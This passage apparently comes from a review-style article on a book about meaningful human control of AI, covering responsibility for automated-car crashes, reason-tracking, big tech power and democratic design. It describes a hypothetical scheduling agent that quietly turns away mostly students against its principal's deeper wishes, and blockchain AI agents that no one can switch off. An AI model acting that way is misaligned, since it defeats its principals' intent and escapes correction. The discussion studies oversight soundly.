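Suppose investigators then find an email in which a manager writes that the car cannot detect people at night, that the company will be blamed if it hits one, that the decision is hers, and that she is releasing the car before the holidays anyway. Tracing now succeeds, and the culpability gap closes. If we also count her reasons as the relevant ones, the car was under meaningful human control when it killed the man. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the same perverse-sounding result for a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful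 attack. This kind of control means that there is someone to blame, and a system under it can still do terrible things.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors later charged the operator on board, who had been in a position to intervene. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it is too simple to hold only the operator responsible. Uber had chosen to test features that were not yet safe on a public road, and Arizona had allowed it in order to attract technology companies. They think Uber and the state both bear some moral culpability, at least at first sight, and owe the victim's family and the public an explanation.

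Besides software changes, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest preventing such crashes with new training and licensing for drivers and with separate lanes for automated vehicles, so that cars that cannot deal safely with pedestrians never encounter them.

### From conditions to requirements

An engineer might accept all this and still not know how to apply it. She might not know how to identify the relevant human, or whether a car has to check that its driver has a proper moral understanding. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) raise questions of this kind and propose four properties that a development team can work towards. The group included engineers, designers and philosophers, among them van den Hoven.

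The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car makers already specify the conditions in which an automated system *can* drive, such as types of road and weather, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would have them also specify where it *ought* to. The second requires the people and the AI to have appropriate and compatible representations, so that, for instance, driver and car do not each represent the other as in charge. The third requires a person's responsibility to match their ability and authority to control the system. The fourth requires explicit links between what the AI does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

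Applied to the crash, the first of these would have made someone decide whether the car should drive on unlit roads at all, and the third rules out putting the whole burden on a driver with one second to react. But they leave open how much ability is enough and who gets to set the boundaries of the moral domain. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues place their proposal somewhere between theory and engineering. Work continues at Delft, where Suryana (2026) wrote the dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.

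### Good reasons and actual reasons

The manager's email raises a more philosophical problem. Her reason for releasing the car was not a good one. Philosophers call the reason a person acts on a motivating reason, and they call reasons that really count for or against an action normative. Herman Veluwenkamp argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that a system under meaningful human control has to track normative reasons, and that designing for the wrong kind is morally problematic. On this view the manager's car was never under meaningful human control, a conclusion many people will find more natural.

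However, Veluwenkamp sees that this has a drawback. Many consequentialists think that normative reasons are the same for everyone, so if an action makes the world better, everyone has a reason to do it. A car that tracks reasons of this sort is not tracking any particular person's reasons, so tracking cannot help us work out who is responsible. Supporters of the framework therefore seem to need reasons that belong to particular people, which commits them to one side of an old dispute in ethics.

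Kozlovski doubts that systems should always track good reasons. For example, a gambling addict might tell his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. He has no good reason to go, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. A moral design domain could help by excluding the passenger's choice of destination from what the car may judge.

Kozlovski's main objection is that even good reasons often fail to settle what to do. He borrows Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Similarly, there may be good reasons to give an organ to patient A and different good reasons to give it to patient B. If a system recommends A on the basis of precise scores, those scores rely on an invented unit of measurement, and a doctor who follows the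 recommendation cannot really explain why B did not get the organ.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the machine to weigh the options. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that the people in a system can respond to reasons, and need not build values into the machine. A system might rule out the plainly bad options and leave the choice between A and B to the doctor. Kozlovski mentions flagging such cases for a human as a possible solution. This would be slow if the cases are as common as he thinks, and it would fail if the doctor got into the habit of agreeing with whatever the system recommended.

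### AI agents

Handing hard choices to a person also assumes that the choices come one at a time. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, consider AI agents that plan and carry out long series of small actions. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. But most of the people it turns away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader cares a great deal about supervising them and would be dismayed if she saw the pattern.

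The agent has tracked the leader's proximal reasons almost perfectly but missed a distal one, which a human secretary would probably have picked up from working in the department. Tracing is also hard to satisfy, since reviewing every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and she may review the overall pattern too late. Baum and colleagues reply that she should state her distal reasons in advance, in a form that the agent can follow, and revise them when she sees what it has done. They answer Veluwenkamp's worry about whose reasons these are by arguing that the duty to make time for students is hers because she is their supervisor, whatever reasons people in general may have. This answer limits the theory to cases where someone has such a role.

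Baum and colleagues hold that if the agent still turns students away, she must answer to the students even when she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. That would close the gap in moral accountability, provided she understands the agent well enough to give them a real explanation. The culpability gap would remain, since a person can owe an explanation without deserving blame.

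## Political power and big tech, and how the book was received

Santoni de Sio told Delta a few months before the book appeared that the more people use certain tools, the more power the makers of those tools gain over them. He named Google and Facebook as clear cases, but spent most of the interview on universities like his own. He said that lecturers, himself included, teach engineering students that technology is never neutral, then prepare their next class with Microsoft Teams or Google Drive because these tools are quick or the university supplies them. He argued that by relying on such platforms, universities allow "a sort of colonisation" by the views of private companies, which may limit teachers' choice of tools and influence the ideas they pass on.

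Santoni de Sio was making two independent claims here. The first is that tools carry views about society. For example, a teaching platform that reports how many minutes each student had a text open suggests that minutes are a good measure of study. The second is that dependence gives the supplier power. A university that has kept its files and run its exams on one company's software for ten years can hardly refuse a price rise, even if the software is harmless. This second claim is the republican one, and it is easier to defend because it doesn't require showing that the software carries political views. Santoni de Sio wondered whether lecturers could organise to protect their universities' independence, and he suspected that the companies win because they are cheaper or faster.

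### From control over machines to power over people

Chapter 9, on the social dimensions of meaningful human control, comes between the book's theory of control and its part on democracy. Abbink and colleagues, including Santoni de Sio, explain most clearly how control and democracy are connected. They find two ideals in the phrase "meaningful human control". The moral ideal is to keep individual people in control and responsible within a complex system. The political ideal is for society to keep some control over how technology develops. This political ideal is contrary to technological determinism, the doctrine that technology is the main force shaping human life. They illustrate the doctrine with Marx's aphorism that the hand-mill gives you the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist.

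A system can satisfy the moral ideal but fail the political one. Suppose the owner of a social network dislikes a proposed tax on technology companies and, before an election, has the network's feed show fewer posts supporting the tax. The feed closely tracks her reasons and would stop doing this if she changed her mind. Its behaviour also traces back to her, and she knows exactly what it does and accepts that the decision was hers. But the people who wrote the posts cannot find out what happened to them, let alone overrule her.

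Tracing gives these people someone to blame, but not the power to make her answer to them. Because they lack that power, she dominates them, and would even if she left the feed alone. This is why Maas cites Francis Fukuyama and colleagues, who compare the power of big tech to a loaded gun on a table.

A defender of meaningful human control could reply that tracking requires a system to respond to the *relevant* moral reasons, and that the users' reasons are surely relevant, so the feed was never under meaningful human control. The reply is fair, and it fits the work in which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count a society's norms among the reasons a car should follow. But someone has to decide whose reasons are relevant, and if the owner decides, she regains her power. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio leave such questions to public debate, much of which now takes place on feeds like hers.

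Santoni de Sio states most of this argument himself. He told Delta that toolmakers gain power over users, and the political ideal comes from Abbink and colleagues. In a review titled *Mark Coeckelbergh, AI Ethics, Mit Press, 2021* (2021), he wrote that companies such as Google and Facebook are under no effective economic, legal, political or social control. He complained that Coeckelbergh had missed the origin of their power, which Santoni de Sio located in the design of the infrastructures that collect people's data and in their monopolistic character. The case of a system that passes both tests and still dominates people is a reconstruction. It connects his theory of control to the republican theory of freedom and explains why a philosopher who cares about control would go on to write about democracy.

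*Digital Domination* discusses a paper by Sparks and Jayaram, who argue that government by algorithm could reduce domination. They say an algorithm has no will of its own, leaves officials less discretion, and decides on loans without being affected by hunger, as a person might be. But they add that if customers cannot challenge the decisions of a bank's algorithm, it may transmit the will of the people who made it.

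### Designing for democracy

The remedies in chapters 10 to 12 all have a history outside the book. Deliberation, the first remedy named in the title of chapter 10, means settling public questions by exchanging reasons as well as counting votes. Its best-known theorist, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, thinks the right procedure for discussion can make a decision legitimate. A designer might try to build such a procedure into a website, for instance by showing voters the best argument on each side before they choose.

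Viader Guerrero (2024), a Delft philosopher who has since worked with Santoni de Sio, criticises this kind of project in *Beyond the Digital Public Sphere*. He argues that ethical designers of social media have unknowingly adopted Habermas's picture, and that they behave like unelected lawmakers, for whom a good user is one who uses the product as they intended. His example is the phone function that lets people block an app after a time limit they set themselves, which followed a campaign by an organisation founded by Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist. The function made users responsible for their own attention but left the apps just as distracting, and the designers made that choice alone. Viader Guerrero wants people without expertise to claim a place in the design process as equals, without waiting for a kind designer to invite them. That would be more democratic, but the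 people who push their way in are likely to be the best organised and may not speak for the rest.

Experimentation, the other half of chapter 10, offers a way to proceed when deliberation does not produce agreement. People try an arrangement on a small scale, see what it does and change it. DiSalvo (2022), in *Design as Democratic Inquiry*, argues that design experiments can help keep local democracies vibrant. A town might test an app for reporting potholes and discover that people in its poorest district do not use it. In a 2018 Domus interview, *How can design contribute to democracy?*, DiSalvo said that making political processes simpler and more accessible is important but reduces democracy to a set of mechanisms. Following the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, he also wants design to make room for conflict. Residents could use the same pothole reports to map the streets that the town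 never repairs, which the council might not welcome.

Technology companies constantly run experiments in which they show two versions of a page to different users and keep the one that earns more. An experiment would be democratic if the people in it knew about it, helped decide what counts as success and could call it off.

Chapter 11 goes beyond argument to aesthetic engagement. In philosophy, "aesthetic" can refer to perception in general as well as to art and beauty. Viader Guerrero uses Jacques Rancière's phrase "distribution of the sensible", which roughly means the arrangement that determines what people in a society can see and hear, and whose words count as speech. A customer who has ordered a pizza sees the courier as a dot on a map. A play about couriers could show the customer a person waiting in the rain outside a restaurant, and might make a complaint about pay sound more like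 a political claim than grumbling. Routledge's web page has "affective" in the title instead of "aesthetic", which would put the emphasis on emotion. Theatre works through both perception and emotion, so the difference may matter little in practice.

Santoni de Sio has since taken this idea into the classroom. At a philosophy of technology conference in Eindhoven in June 2025, he ran a symposium with Viader Guerrero and Aarón Moreno Inglés on teaching engineering ethics through "aesthetic and embodied experiences". According to IEAI, an institute for AI ethics in Munich, they held an interactive session on a new teaching approach that uses performative arts to examine space and power. Moreno Inglés, a doctoral researcher at Delft, had also co-led the university workshop that Santoni de Sio was preparing when he spoke to Delta. The workshop had the same title as the book. A student who has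 to stand silently in a corner while others rearrange the room learns something about power that a definition leaves out, but may not go on to design better software.

### Anti-power

The other half of chapter 11 is about anti-power, the power to resist domination. Philip Pettit set out the idea in a 1996 article. *Digital Domination* quotes him as saying that freedom requires both open doors and "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little or no consequence to themselves. Pettit described three ways to give people anti-power: protect them against the resources of the powerful, regulate how the powerful use those resources, or give people new resources.

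A university that depends on Teams could benefit from all three. A law could forbid Microsoft to read lecturers' files, and a regulator could require it to let customers move their data elsewhere. Universities could also bargain together, as Dutch universities have done through SURF, their information technology cooperative. In 2021, after the Dutch data protection authority warned about the privacy risks of Google's education software, SURF and its counterpart for schools kept Google as a supplier but negotiated changes to how it handled their data.

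This example supports Santoni de Sio's argument, because it shows that organised customers can influence a very large company. It also suggests that art can contribute to anti-power but is not enough on its own. A performance may persuade lecturers that they have a common problem, but they would still need a lawyer and a credible threat to leave.

### Who belongs to the public

All these proposals assume that we know who should have a say. Chapter 12 uses postcolonial and more-than-human design to question that assumption. Postcolonial designers ask how technology continues the inequalities left by colonial rule, and they try to start from the knowledge and needs of people whom designers in rich countries usually overlook. Santoni de Sio uses the "colonisation" of Dutch universities as a metaphor, and Delft is hardly a typical victim. A school in Ghana that adopts the same software also depends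 on a foreign company, but it has far less bargaining power, and the designers are unlikely to have had its pupils in mind. Consulting a few Ghanaian teachers at the end of the design process would not change that relationship.

Designers who take a more-than-human approach count animals, plants and ecosystems among those a design affects. If a data centre takes its cooling water from a river, the fish have an interest in the plans. They cannot deliberate, or hold anti-power in any ordinary sense, so someone has to represent them. If that representative does a bad job, the fish cannot dismiss them. A republican could answer that other people can do so through a court or an election, but this protects the fish only as far as those people care about them.

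In a second sense of "more-than-human", technologies themselves take part in action. Viader Guerrero draws on the philosopher Karen Barad to describe social media as practices that people and devices carry out together, so that a feed comes to matter only when a finger scrolls through it. This usefully corrects the idea that designers determine everything, but it is in tension with the part of the book on responsibility. If agency belongs to the whole arrangement of fingers, phones and software, a company can more easily say that nobody in particular caused the harm. Anyone who supports both ideas has to hold that many things can contribute to an action but only people are responsible for it.

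### Whether democracies can check big tech

Democratic design is of little use if democratic institutions are too weak to enforce it. Veitch (2025), a legal scholar in Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that neither democracies nor the strictest authoritarian governments can hold the power of new AI technologies to account. One reason he gives, citing Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, is that large firms move easily across borders while the agencies that enforce the law are small, underfunded and confined to one country. Many governments also buy from these firms. A government that buys facial recognition to watch its own citizens has reason to keep quiet about how well it works.

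The other part is about AI itself. Veitch thinks that autonomous systems are moving outside the distinction between legal and illegal, a condition he calls "a-legality". When a company copies books to train a model, a court can decide whether it broke the law. But the trained system makes decisions of its own, and it is not a legal person, has no intentions that a court would recognise and does not fear punishment. His most worrying examples are AI agents that run on blockchains (records shared among many computers) and manage their own money with no single operator in charge.

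This second argument proves less than Veitch wants. A dog is not a legal person either, and courts have long held owners liable for what their dogs do. Most AI systems run on machines that some company owns, and the company can be liable for releasing a system it cannot control, much as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci blame the commander who sends out an unpredictable weapon. The blockchain agents are a harder case, because if nobody can switch an agent off, punishing whoever released it comes too late to stop it. The tracing condition then gives a reason to forbid the release, but a ban needs a state able and willing to enforce it, which leads back to Veitch's first argument.

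That argument is the more serious one for Santoni de Sio, who counts governments among those that may use AI to steer politics. He therefore cannot rely on them to want the democratic designs he proposes. Still, the evidence shows that holding these companies to account is difficult and that some governments would prefer not to try, but it does not show that it is impossible. *Digital Domination* starts from much the same difficulties, adds that companies innovate faster than states can regulate, and concludes that people need better ways to hold companies to account, both within and across borders.

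Other critics accept that democracies can act but think they should act on ownership and infrastructure. *People's Compute* (2025) argues that letting people contest the decisions of particular AI applications does not go far enough to protect their autonomy. It argues that designers should turn to the underlying infrastructure, work with collectives instead of individual users, and face actual power relations. Maas also thinks that consulting stakeholders is not enough, and suggests exploring other models of ownership. For example, if Delft replaced Teams with a program that its own lecturers had helped design, but ran it on servers rented from Microsoft, the university would still depend on Microsoft.

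Santoni de Sio can agree with much of this, since his 2021 review had already traced the power of big tech to infrastructure and monopoly, and warned that concrete action for ethical AI is unlikely to succeed while technological power is concentrated in a few hands. So the disagreement is mostly about what "design" includes. The critics are right that it is too narrow if it covers only software and procedures for using it, but if it also covers who owns the servers, they are adding detail to his programme.

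A change of owner would not by itself end domination, either. A ministry that ran the universities' servers could read their files as easily as Microsoft can, and a lecturer who had criticised the minister might prefer that Microsoft ran them. Public ownership protects freedom only if the people who depend on the system can inspect it and overrule those who run it, so deliberation and anti-power are needed here too.

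In *Empowering Digital Democracy*, Fischli and Muldoon (2024) describe two attempts to combine these things. D-CENT and DECODE, both funded by the European Union, produced platforms for citizen participation and digital public infrastructure. Fischli and Muldoon see them as a model of decentralised participatory democracy, in which political communities build collective power and citizens take part directly. The projects are good evidence that public bodies can build such systems and that people can govern technology in ways other than voting for a regulator. They are weaker evidence against Veitch, because a city can run an excellent participation platform while its residents still get their news from a feed that a company controls.

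### Reception

No academic journal appears to have reviewed the book. Its first public discussion was at its launch in Delft on 11 June 2024. According to Mondai's announcement, Santoni de Sio was to talk with Cristina Zaga, who works on human-centred design at the University of Twente, and the Utrecht philosopher Uğur Aytaç. Aytaç was a good choice to discuss the political chapters, since he has argued that social media companies dominate citizens by controlling how they communicate online.

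Later scholars have used the book for particular points. Kozlovski draws on its account of responsibility gaps in a paper that then challenges meaningful human control itself. Capasso cites it to support her own views on basic income and domination at work. She is a sympathetic reader who had already written with Santoni de Sio about AI, freedom, work and design in an Italian chapter, *IA e politica tra libertà, lavoro e design* (Capasso and Santoni de Sio, 2024), published the month before the book.
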